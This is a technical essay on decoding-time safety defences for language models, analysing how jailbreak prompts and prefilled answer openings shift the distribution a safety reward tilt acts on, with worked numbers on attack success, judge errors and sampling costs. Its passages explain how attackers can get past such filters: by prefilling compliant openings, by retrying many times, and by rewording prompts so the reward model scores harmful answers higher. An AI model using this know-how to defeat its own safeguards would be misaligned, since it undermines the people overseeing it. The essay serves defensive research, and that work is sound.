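# Adversarial Prompts and Prefilled Responses as Shifts in the Distribution That a Reward Tilt Acts On

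## How prompts and prefilled text change what a reward tilt acts on

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that already stands in front of it: the prompt x, and whatever part of the answer exists so far. The software around the model draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the answer and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

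π0(y|x) = π0(y₁|x) · π0(y₂|x, y₁) · π0(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

This π0 is the base distribution, meaning the model's distribution over answers before anyone modifies its output at run time. The term applies both to a model that has only been pretrained to predict text and to a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests.

Reward-tilted sampling modifies it without retraining the model. It needs a second model, a safety reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r(x,y), high for answers that look safe and low for answers that look harmful. The reward tilt then reweights every possible answer:

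π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(λ·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

The tilt strength λ sets how much reward counts relative to base probability. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^λ. At λ = 0, nothing changes. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The tilted distribution also achieves the highest possible average reward after a penalty of 1/λ times the KL divergence from π0 (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another). So λ is the inverse of the KL penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training.

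Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the tilt in a more general form, with any suitable function of the answer in place of exp(λ·r), and point out that each prompt has its own normalising constant. A model therefore has a separate tilted distribution for each context, each with a different starting distribution.

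It is impossible to list every answer, so in practice the tilt is applied token by token as the answer is generated. The exact form multiplies the base probability of each candidate token by the value V of the resulting prefix, where V is the average of exp(λ·r) over the base model's continuations of that prefix. Zhao and colleagues train functions to approximate V, since computing it exactly would require summing over every continuation. *IMMUNE* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method, built specifically to defend models that read both images and text against hostile prompts. At each step, Immune takes a few likely next tokens, estimates the average safety reward of each one's continuations, and multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that average divided by a constant α, which corresponds to 1/λ. Because Immune exponentiates the average reward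 instead of averaging the exponentials, it generally does not sample from the exact tilt of whole answers, but the idea is the same and the base distribution enters it in the same way.

### Three contexts, one set of weights

In all of these formulas, the base distribution is conditional. It gives the model's probabilities given the context, which consists of the prompt and any text already placed in the answer. An attacker who can write part of the context can change this distribution without changing the model's weights.

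An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is written to make a model give an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. It replaces the prompt x with another prompt x′, but the model still writes the answer from the beginning. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer and that the model must continue. It can leave x unchanged. If the prefill is k tokens long, the model samples the rest of the answer from π0 given x and those k tokens.

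Suppose someone asks a chat model to forge a doctor's note, with invented numbers throughout. When asked plainly, the model opens its answer compliantly 1% of the time. It finishes the note after 90% of compliant openings and never writes it after a refusing one, so it complies with probability 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If an attacker rewords the request so that the model opens compliantly 60% of the time, the probability rises to 54%. If the attacker instead keeps the plain request and prefills the answer with a compliant opening, the probability is 90%, because the factor of 0.01 no longer applies.

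Adding a tilt with reward 1 for refusing, reward 0 for complying and λ = 3 multiplies the probability of each refusal relative to each compliant answer by e³, or about 20.

| Context | Refuses, before tilt | Complies, before tilt | Complies, after tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial prompt | 46% | 54% | 5.5% |
| Plain request with prefill | 10% | 90% | 31% |

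In each row, the tilt multiplies the odds of refusal by 20, which is the most it can do at this strength. The rows differ in the odds of refusal before the tilt. A developer who chose λ from the first row would have reason to be satisfied with it, but the model would still produce the note almost a third of the time in the last row.

There is some evidence for the crude assumption that the opening of an answer determines nearly everything. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". They interpret this as a sign of shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

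The example obscures two complications, the first of which concerns the prefill. Once the opening is fixed, answers with any other opening have probability zero, and no reward can raise it because the tilt only multiplies existing probabilities. The model can then refuse only by changing course partway through the answer, which may be rare in the base distribution. The 10% in the table represents these changes of course.

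The adversarial prompt raises a different problem because x appears in the reward as well as in π0. Ghosal and colleagues define the attacker's aim by the reward of the answer to the *original* request, but the reward estimate that steers the decoder takes the adversarial prompt as input. If the rewording also makes the reward model worse at distinguishing safe answers from harmful ones, the factor of 20 shrinks along with the odds it was supposed to correct. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is probably imperfect and itself open to attack.

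### Who can write which part of the context

People using a chat window can write only prompts, but programmers who call a model through an API can sometimes also supply the start of its answer, mostly for innocent reasons. Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended doing this to skip preambles, force a format such as JSON, and keep a character consistent in role play. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes the same feature and gives an example in which the caller starts the answer with a Python code block so that code has to follow. When DeepSeek's models reason before answering, the caller can also supply the last part of the reasoning, according to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*. This slightly widens the attack surface, because hostile text can be placed in the reasoning instead of the visible answer.

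Access to prefilling varies by provider and changes over time. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a library that gives programmers one interface to many providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefills, but Anthropic no longer supports them on all its models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record on 5 February that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilling, and on 7 October that a prefill can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Rejecting prefills makes the last row of the table unavailable to a provider's callers, but it also removes a feature that some of them used and does not affect the row above.

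For this reason researchers treat the two attacks as separate threat models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a training method for more robust refusals, states that prefilling assumes control over the start of the answer, while the prompt-based attacks in its main experiments do not. A defence can do well against one attack and badly against the other, so a success rate means little unless we know which one the attacker could use.

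Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write any prompt and prefill, choose the sampling settings, and leave out the reward tilt. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) notes that someone running such a model locally can disable the safeguards around it. A decoding-time defence acts while the answer is generated and does not change the weights. Because it is part of the program that samples the tokens, it protects against people who send text to that program but not against the person who runs it. Any protection against that person has to come from the weights themselves.

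The interesting case for a reward tilt is one where an attacker writes the prompt, and perhaps the opening of the response, while a defender runs the decoding. Ghosal and colleagues see an advantage for the defender because the defence can respond to the prompt the attacker has chosen, whereas safety training has to prepare for all prompts in advance. This seems right for a single exchange, but it is less clear when the attacker can see a prompt fail and try another.

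### How researchers score attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. The results therefore depend on how harm is judged. Qi and colleagues call the same share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack, which gives a baseline. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. On harmful requests, it is roughly one minus the attack success rate. On harmless requests, it measures lost usefulness, since a defence that refuses everything would score perfectly against attacks but be useless.

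Checking responses against a list of phrases takes the least compute of any way to judge them, so it can cover some 215,000 responses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses this check as its primary measure. A response counts as a successful attack if it does not begin with a provider's block or error message, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and runs to at least ten characters. This wrongly counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack.

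An answer can also be useless to the attacker without being a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack changed only the language of the request. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when scored by keyword matching, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a second language model graded whether the answer refused and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. They read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching could mislead in the same way about a decoding-time defence, because if strong reweighting turns an answer into irrelevant text, the attack will be counted as a success.

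Nguyen and colleagues found that neither judge was consistently stricter than the other, so readers cannot simply correct for a difference in strictness. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the language attack 62.7%, far above the grading model's figure, but gave an attack based on fictional framing zero, compared with 37.3% from the grading model. The study had no independent labels for the individual answers, so it could not determine which judge was right.

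*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests model judges against 6,642 human labels. Its labellers rated answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance without reservations), with 3 and above counting as harmful. On answers that attacks had produced, the accuracy of four published safety judges often fell close to chance, and many attacks owed part of their reported success to harmless answers that the judges flagged. However, the labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so that judge had misclassified every harmless answer in the sample. Performance on ordinary refusals is presumably much better. Because of this selection, the audit also can't measure how much harmful text that first judge missed. The labellers judged harm by whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never work, while the grading scheme in Nguyen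 and colleagues' study gives higher scores to specific and convincing content.

These errors matter for the defence as well as its evaluation, because a safety reward model does much the same job as a model judge and has to score the same distorted text.

The number of attempts affects the measured success rate about as much as the choice of judge does. Researchers commonly count a request as a success if *any* of several responses to it passes, so the rate rises with the number of responses. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, as Nguyen and colleagues note. In the invented example, a plain request that succeeds 0.9% of the time would succeed about 60% of the time if sent a hundred times. The tilt would lower that to about 4%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older model, each of their 50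 requests a hundred times in its original wording and at an ordinary randomness setting. Keyword matching found a success for every request and the grading model found one for half of them, though some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated. With one response per request, both judges had found no successes. A low success rate from single attempts therefore shows that harmful answers are improbable under the conditional base distribution, but they may still appear with more attempts.

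Two questions remain about relying on a reward tilt. The first is mostly mathematical. If an attacker has shifted the conditional base distribution by a given amount, can a tilt of fixed strength undo the shift, and how much computation does that take? The second is empirical. Do existing decoding-time defences undo such shifts when the prompt or the opening of the answer is hostile?

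## How far a fixed reward tilt can lower the odds of harm

Fix one context. Sort every answer the model could give into harmful and safe, and let p be the total probability of the harmful ones under the conditional base distribution. The tilt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ·r) and divides it by Z(x). The division affects harmful and safe answers alike, so it drops out of the odds p/(1−p):

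odds of harm after the tilt = odds before × A_harm / A_safe

A_harm is the average of exp(λ·r) over the harmful answers, weighted by their probability, and A_safe is the same average over the safe ones. If the highest and lowest rewards are R apart, A_harm/A_safe cannot fall below exp(−λR), so the tilt lowers the log-odds of harm by at most λR nats.

This derivation doesn't depend on the prompt, so the limit is the same for ordinary and hostile requests. The tilt reaches the limit only if every harmful answer gets the lowest reward and every safe answer gets the highest. A reward model with its scores reversed could instead raise the log-odds of harm by up to λR.

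Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, states a version of the limit for single answers and credits it to earlier work. In text generation, the best policy under a KL penalty gives any answer at most exp(H/β) times its base probability. H is the most reward an answer can receive and 1/β is the tilt strength, so H/β is the same quantity as λR.

If every harmful answer gets the same reward and every safe answer gets a reward higher by Δ, the inequality becomes an equality, and the log-odds of harm fall by exactly λΔ. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), which is about training language models to reason, likewise proves that if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt raises the log-odds of success by exactly the tilt's strength.

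Suppose exp(λΔ) = 1000, so that the tilt lowers the log-odds of harm by 6.9 nats. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

| Harm before the tilt | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Harm after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.91 |

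In the last row, the tilt divides the odds of harm by a thousand, from about 10,000 to 1 down to 10 to 1, but the attacker still succeeds nine times in ten. Most of the change in the final column happens between base rates of 0.99 and 0.9999, which are hard to tell apart from a handful of untilted answers.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that a rare answer overtakes a common one only when its reward advantage, divided by β, makes up for its lower base probability. Behaviour can therefore seem to change suddenly as the reward gap or the tilt strength crosses a threshold. An attacker can cross the same threshold by raising the base odds of harm while the tilt stays fixed. Moving the base rate of harm from 0.001 to 0.999 adds 13.8 nats to the log-odds of harm, twice what this tilt removes.

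### Why an attacker's gain survives the tilt

If there are two reward levels and the reward model is equally accurate in both contexts, the tilt lowers the log-odds of harm by λΔ for both the plain request and the attacked one, so the difference between them doesn't change.

Some evidence suggests that log-odds are a sensible unit for measuring the effect of changing a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured one answer. The study used 800 pairs of question and suggested answer for each model and sampled 200 to 500 responses per condition. Where the suggested answer's probability without the hint was between 0.1 and 0.9, the hint raised that answer's log-odds by roughly the same amount on average, whatever the starting probability.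 The increase varied a lot between individual questions, and much of this variation carried over from one source to another, so the models were easier to sway on some questions than on others.

A hint in a quiz is much milder than a jailbreak, and an adversarial prompt may not add a constant amount. The invariance above only requires the tilt to subtract the same amount in both contexts, whatever amount the prompt adds.

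Guo and colleagues also express the effect of a hint in a trained model as the hint's effect on the base model, plus the change training made on the hinted prompt, minus the change training made on the unhinted prompt. If a decoding-time tilt replaces the training, the two changes are both −λΔ and cancel, so the attacker keeps the full effect that the hostile context had on the base model.

### What a prefill adds

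The value V of a prefix, the average of exp(λ·r) over the base model's continuations, gives the tilted probability of any opening. As Zhao and colleagues show, it is the base probability reweighted by the value of what has been written so far:

π(opening|x) = π0(opening|x) · V(x, opening) / V(x)

V(x) is the value before the answer begins. An opening that usually leads to harm has a low value, so the tilt makes the model less likely to start that way. A prefill avoids this reduction because the model doesn't sample the opening.

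A hypothetical model opens compliantly 1% of the time. It answers harmfully after 99% of those openings and never after any other opening. The weight exp(λ·r) is 1 for harmful answers and 1000 for safe ones. Then V(x, opening) for a compliant opening is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1000, or about 11, and V(x) is about 990. Their ratio is 0.011, so the tilted model opens compliantly with probability 0.00011. After a compliant opening, it answers harmfully 9% of the time instead of 99%, so the overall harm rate is about 0.00001.

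If an attacker writes the compliant opening, the first of those reductions disappears and the tilted model's harm rate is 0.09. The prefill makes harm 100 times more likely in the untilted model and about 9,000 times more likely in the tilted one. The 9,000 is the product of a factor of 100, because the base model seldom opens that way, and a factor of 90, because the tilt makes such openings even rarer. The log-odds rise by 9.2 nats in both models, which is the invariance described in the last section, but the relative increase in probability is much larger in the tilted model.

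After the prefill, the tilt can reduce harm only by making the 1% of continuations that turn back more likely. If only 0.01% turned back, the tilted harm rate would be 0.91, as in the last row of the table. If none did, no tilt would help, however strong. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), an infinitely strong tilt becomes the policy that maximises the reward, but it can still give only answers that the base model can produce.

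A language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but decoding software routinely does when it keeps only the few most likely tokens. Ghosal and colleagues ran Immune with ten candidate tokens per step. If the first word of a refusal isn't among those ten, no reward can make Immune choose it at that step.

### Tilting whole answers and tilting tokens

The λR limit applies to the exact tilt of whole answers. A decoder that samples from this distribution one token at a time multiplies each candidate token's base probability by V(prefix with the token) / V(prefix). Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, because each is the numerator of one factor and the denominator of the next. The product is exp(λ·r)/V(x), which stays between exp(−λR) and exp(λR) however long the answer is.

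The cancellation fails without exact values. Immune instead uses average rewards and renormalises at every step, so each step can change a token's probability by a factor of up to exp(λR). For a whole answer of T tokens, the limit is exp(T·λR).

Suppose a prefilled answer has ten points where the model might stop and refuse, and the base model refuses with probability 0.1% at each. The model then completes the harmful answer 99% of the time, and the exact tilt with a factor of 1000 lowers this to 9%. A decoder like Immune's, with the same λ and reward, compares refusing with continuing at each point. Refusing has the highest possible average reward, and continuing has nearly the lowest because the model so seldom refuses later. The decoder therefore multiplies the odds of refusing by nearly 1000 at each point, which makes refusal about as likely as not every time. The harm rate after all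 ten points is 0.11%. In this example, the decoder lowers the log-odds of harm by 11.4 nats, compared with 6.9 for the exact tilt.

The exact tilt is milder because V includes the later chances to refuse. At the first of the ten points, going on leaves a 0.9% chance of a later refusal, which raises its value from 1 to about 10. The exact tilt then favours refusing by a factor of only about 100. In the averaged version, those later chances shift the average by only 0.9% of the reward gap, so it applies almost the full correction at each of the ten points.

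The overshoot could help stop prefilled answers, but it also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly preferred refusing a harmless request by the full gap, the same numbers would raise the needless refusal rate from 91% to 99.9%. The larger limit is also not always reached. When all the relevant differences in reward fall on a single token, a per-token tilt can act only once and gains nothing.

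*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), an early paper on steering a decoder with a value function, notes that its token-wise objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that, for at least some language models, the KL divergence between the distributions produced by renormalising at each token and by renormalising over whole answers grows linearly with the maximum answer length. The theorem covers decoders that prune unlikely tokens, so it doesn't transfer directly to reward tilts, but the same difference in renormalisation separates token-wise tilts from whole-answer ones.

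Zhao and colleagues correct for this discrepancy by generating several answers in parallel and weighting each partial answer by how far the estimated value before a token disagrees with the average of the estimates after it. When the estimates are exact, the weights are equal and no correction is needed. Otherwise, copying and dropping partial answers according to their weights moves the sample closer to the exact tilt, but takes more computation.

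Liu compares two bounds that show how much the cancellation matters. The whole-answer bound on the optimal policy is exp(H/β). Multiplying the limits for the separate steps, as an earlier analysis did, gives exp(H(H+1)/β). When H and β are both 10, the first bound is about 2.7 and the second is about 60,000.

Liu also points out that the tighter argument requires that each action determine the next state, as it does when a model appends a token to a text. The argument fails when the next state is partly random. An AI agent that searches the web mid-answer seems closer to the random case, because the decoder can reweight the agent's tokens but not the page the search returns. The λR limit probably shouldn't be applied to such agents without further work.

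### Raising λ

The obvious way to lower the harm rates in the table is to use a stronger tilt. Reducing a base harm rate of 0.9999 to 0.001 requires a λΔ of 16.1 nats, of which 9.2 bring the odds of harm to even and 6.9 lower them from there. The tilt must then favour safe answers by a factor of ten million instead of a thousand, which in theory requires a λ only about 2.3 times as large.

Strengthening the tilt to resist attacks also increases needless refusals of harmless requests when the reward model wrongly favors refusing. Suppose the base model refuses a harmless question about medicine once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores refusals above the useful answer by half the gap between safe and harmful responses. The original tilt multiplies the odds of refusing by the square root of 1000, so the model refuses 3% of the time. The stronger tilt multiplies them by the square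 root of ten million, which raises the refusal rate to 76%. These numbers are also invented, and half the gap is a bad mistake for a reward model, but one would expect such a mistake on a borderline question. Since a single λ applies to all requests, choosing it means weighing resistance to attacks against needless refusals.

A stronger tilt also magnifies smaller errors in the reward. *PoEM* (2026), which tries to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning by combining existing models, shows that if a reward differs from the intended one by at most ε on every answer, the KL divergence between the two tilted distributions is at most λ²ε²/2. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 nats for the original tilt and 1.3 nats for the stronger one. The bound requires the error to be small on *every* answer, including the ones attackers look for, which the base model almost never gives in ordinary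 use.

A stronger tilt does not necessarily reduce harm. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a paper about image generators with a similar reward tilt, shows that the average reward never falls as the tilt strengthens, because it rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative. The harm rate, however, can rise when rewards take more than two values. Suppose half of all answers are harmful, and the reward model gives 0.6 to every safe answer, 0 to 90% of the harmful ones, and 0.9 to the other 10%, which are phrased in a reassuring way. As λ increases, the average reward keeps rising, but the harm rate falls from 50% to 28% at λ = 3 and is 67% at λ = 10, because by then the tilt has shifted most of the probability to the harmful answers that score 0.9.

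Developers who worry about needless refusals can mix helpfulness into the reward, but this weakens the tilt where the defender needs it. In *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, the ratio of safe to unsafe answers depends on the difference in helpfulness as well as the safety penalty. An answer that does what the attacker asked may well count as more helpful than a refusal. If the safety penalty is 6.9 nats and the harmful answer has a helpfulness advantage of 2.3, the net tilt is 4.6 nats, which lowers a base harm rate of 0.99 to 0.5. The safety penalty alone would have lowered it to 0.09.

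An alternative is to vary λ by prompt. *Diffusion Steering* sets a target for the average reward and gives each prompt the smallest λ that reaches it, which is zero if the base model already meets the target. With a two-level safety reward and a target harm rate of 0.001, the first row of the table would get no tilt and the last row would get the full 16.1 nats. This suits the problem much better than a fixed λ, but it requires estimating how the base model behaves in each new context, either from samples or with a learned predictor. It would also still push the model towards refusing a harmless request whose useful answers score below the target.

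One can also change the starting distribution and leave λ alone. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that the KL penalty is the weak point in safety training. The penalty ties the trained model to a reference model given the same harmful prompt, so any harmful answer the reference could produce keeps some probability, even at the optimum. They keep the penalty, since without it a model could drift into refusing everything, but give the reference a safer version of the prompt, with an added instruction to follow ethical guidelines. They do this only for prompts already labelled harmful. In the table, this amounts to starting from a higher row with the same tilt.

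The gain in their tests was moderate. On 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, averaged over the plain requests and ten attacks, the attack success rate fell from 28.4% with ordinary preference training to 20.9%. On the HarmBench benchmark it fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. The model's score for general helpfulness also fell, from 6.8 to 6.6. These are 2024 results for an open model of the time. The altered prompt was present only during training, so the improvement had to carry over to the unaltered hostile prompts used in testing.

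### What the reward model gets to see

So far the reward gap Δ has been the same for every prompt. If the reward model takes the attacker's prompt as input, as Immune's does, the gap becomes Δ(x′), and the log-odds of harm after the tilt are the base log-odds under x′ minus λΔ(x′). If a rewording halves the gap, a tilt that divided the odds of harm by 1000 now divides them by about 32, and a base harm rate of 0.99 falls to 0.76 instead of 0.09. If the gap disappears, the tilt has no effect, and if the rewording makes the reward model score the harmful answer higher than the safe one, the tilt raises the odds of harm.

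Scoring the answer against the plain request would close this route. This is easy in a benchmark, because the researchers wrote the plain request. A deployed system receives only the hostile version, so another model would have to recover the plain request from it, and the attacker could target that model instead. The approach could still be worthwhile, since restating what a prompt asks for may be easier than resisting it, but the remaining vulnerability has to be measured.

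A reward model could also score the answer alone, so that no words in the prompt reach it directly. But an answer such as "yes, both at once" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so it can't be scored reliably without the question. The attacker also keeps some indirect influence, because the prompt affects the form of the answer, and an answer in an odd form may be harder to score. Scoring the answer alone seems more robust for long answers whose harm is plain from the text, but it seems a poor choice for short answers.

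A reward tilt can have no effect on a prefilled response if the reward model scores the opening along with the continuation. Many people would want to score both, since the reader gets the whole answer. But suppose the reward model marks an answer as harmful if any part of it is harmful. If the attacker's opening already contains something harmful, every continuation gets the lowest score, including one that breaks off and refuses. The reward range over continuations is then zero, so the reward cancels when we normalize by Z, and the tilted distribution is identical to the base distribution however large λ is.

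The tilt weakens when the opening narrows the gap between the scores of refusals and harmful answers. If the opening lowered every continuation's score by the same amount, the reduction would cancel and the tilt would work as before. Suppose instead that the opening lowers the score of a late refusal from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the score of a completed harmful answer at 0. With exp(λ) = 1000, the tilt then only halves the odds of harm, so a base rate of 0.99 falls to 0.98. If the reward model ignored the opening, the rate would fall to 0.09.

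If the reward model can't see the opening, it may score a harmful continuation too highly, because the second half of a set of instructions can look harmless without the first. It would be better to show the reward model the opening but have it score only what the continuation adds, so that a refusal after a harmful opening gets the full reward. Immune's reward estimate uses the prompt and all of the answer so far, presumably including any prefill, so how well it works after a harmful opening depends on how its reward model scores answers that start badly and recover.

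### An aligned model as an earlier tilt

The base distribution in these formulas often comes from a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* that any fine-tuned model can be read as a reward tilt of the model it came from, with an implicit reward that may fail to generalise to prompts unlike those in training.

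On this reading, there are two tilts, and their effects on the log-odds of harm add. The decoding-time tilt can lower the log-odds by at most λR in any context. The effect of the earlier tilt depends on the implicit reward in that context, which has no fixed range because it is defined as the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each answer's probability. The earlier tilt can therefore lower the odds of harm a lot on a plainly worded harmful request, but leave them unchanged or even raise them on a strange one.

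Training produces the tilts for all prompts by adjusting a single set of weights, so rewarding a behavior on some prompts can also change the answers to others. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on synthetic questions and then rewarded it for following hints. Its answers to the same questions without hints also drifted substantially, even though the reward did not favor that change.

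*Mission Impossible* shows that a trained tilt can protect unevenly against different attacks. Su and colleagues compared their starting model with a version trained by direct preference optimisation, whose ideal result is exactly a reward tilt of the starting model. The success rate fell from 6% to 0% on the plain AdvBench requests and from 91% to 44% under one attack on the prompt. Under another attack it went from 37% to 39%, so the tilt gave no visible protection there. With 100 requests per attack, a two-point difference means little, but the contrast between the two attacks is too big to be chance.

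In the example with the 1% opening, an exact tilt reduced the chance of the compliant opening by a factor of 90 and the chance of harm after it by a factor of 11. Most of the tilt's effect was on the opening, and a prefill removes that part by supplying the opening itself. So some of the concentration in the opening that Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment would appear even in a model that training had tilted perfectly. How much of the concentration exceeds that amount depends on how often the model would have turned back by itself after a compliant opening.

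## What it costs to sample a safe answer, and what filter errors do

The harm rates in the last section are for the exact tilted distribution. A practical defence approximates it by drawing answers, or pieces of answers, from the base model and favouring the ones that score well. It can only choose among answers the base model generates in the context the attacker has written. If safe answers are rare in that context, finding one takes many draws, however strong the tilt.

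### How many samples a safe answer takes

Best-of-N draws N complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With a perfect safety reward, it returns a harmful answer only if all N are harmful, which has probability p^N when the draws are independent and each is harmful with probability p. For an ordinary request with p = 0.01, two samples reduce this to one in ten thousand. At p = 0.99, the probability is 0.85 with 16 samples, 0.37 with 100 and 0.007 with 500.

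To hold the chance of failure to δ when p is close to 1, best-of-N needs roughly

N ≈ log(1/δ) / (1 − p)

samples. For δ = 1%, that is about 460 samples at p = 0.99 and 46,000 at p = 0.9999. These two contexts are 4.6 nats apart in log-odds. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with the attacker's gain, while the tilt strength needed to cancel that gain grows only in proportion to it.

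Sampling exactly from the tilt also takes many draws when harmful answers are likely. Zhao and colleagues obtain exact samples in their tests by rejection sampling. This method draws an answer from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to its weight, and otherwise draws again. The earlier tilt favours safe answers by a factor of 1000, so the sampler keeps every safe answer and, on average, one harmful answer in a thousand. If the base model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.99, it takes 91 draws on average to keep one answer, and at p = 0.9999 it takes 909. The stronger tilt from the last section needs about 10,000 draws per answer at p = 0.9999, although its λ is only about 2.3 times as large.

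The chance that all N samples fail, averaged over many prompts, falls more slowly with N than the average p raised to the power N. If half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.99, the average p is 0.745, and 0.745^16 is 0.9%. But all sixteen samples fail 43% of the time, because this almost never happens on the first half of the prompts and happens 85% of the time on the second, so further samples help only with the second half.

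*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which is about models attempting difficult tasks, replaces the two values with a beta distribution of failure probabilities. The average failure rate after k attempts then falls roughly as k^(−β), where a smaller β means that more tasks have a failure probability near 1. With β = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many samples.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found evidence of this pattern in repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests from HarmBench on leading models of the time. For each request, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but when averaged over requests it fell as a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it lacked the long tail of very resistant requests. The study measured how rare harmful answers are, whereas the number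 of samples a defender needs depends on how rare safe answers are under hostile prompts. But the averaging works the same way, and attacks probably also succeed much more often on some requests than on others.

Ordinary traffic gives little indication of how many samples a safe answer can require. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. A developer who used such queries to choose N, the number of samples to draw, would conclude that one was enough.

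### Weighted resampling

Best-of-N with a perfect reward returns a safe answer whenever at least one of the N samples is safe, whereas the tilt raises the odds of a safe answer by a finite factor. Weighted resampling follows the tilt more closely. It draws N answers from the base model, weights each by exp(λ·r), and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. As N grows, the distribution of the returned answer approaches the exact tilt.

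The approximation can be poor when N is small. With 64 samples at p = 0.99, there is no safe candidate 53% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the system returns a harmful response, just as it would without the tilt. Including the cases where it has a safe candidate but picks a harmful one, the harm rate is 55%, compared with 9% for the exact tilt. Reducing it to 10% takes about a thousand samples.

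Zhao and colleagues saw the same failure when searching for harmful text instead of safe text. They wanted a small story-writing model to produce stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic, which it rarely did. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and weighted resampling from the base model generally found no qualifying stories. A hostile context makes safe answers rare, so a defender looking for one faces the same search problem.

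### Copying promising partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies weighted resampling to unfinished answers:

1. Start N partial answers from the same context, including any prefill.
2. Extend each one by a token drawn from the base model.
3. Weight each by the estimated value V of the new prefix divided by the estimated value of the old one.
4. Draw N partial answers from this set in proportion to their weights. Promising ones may appear several times, and others disappear.
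5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, use the actual exp(λ·r) instead of an estimate, and return one answer in proportion to the final weights.

Zhao and colleagues call the learned estimates of V twist functions, so their version is known as twisted SMC. A later paper, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), builds on it to target a model's low-reward answers, aiming to make them less likely.

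Copying makes the sample less diverse, because copies share all of their text up to that point. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes a common compromise, which is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that the current set is equivalent to. If the threshold is zero, the procedure never resamples and reduces to ordinary weighted sampling of whole answers.

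SMC helps when safe answers pass through a recognisable intermediate stage. Suppose that after a hostile prefill, the base model hesitates in 10% of its answers, and 10% of those hesitant answers go on to refuse. Only 1% of answers are then safe, so 64 independent samples have a 53% chance of containing no refusal. With exact values of V, SMC starts with about six hesitant answers among its 64 and copies them until they make up about 90% of the set. This creates many more chances for a refusal, and the probability of finding none falls to about 0.4%.

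Copying partial answers doesn't help if there is no halfway stage. In the earlier example, the model might refuse at any of ten points, each with probability 0.1%, and all the answers still under way at a given point have the same value. SMC therefore favours none of them until the first refusal appears. With 64 partial answers, no refusal appears 53% of the time, exactly as with independent samples.

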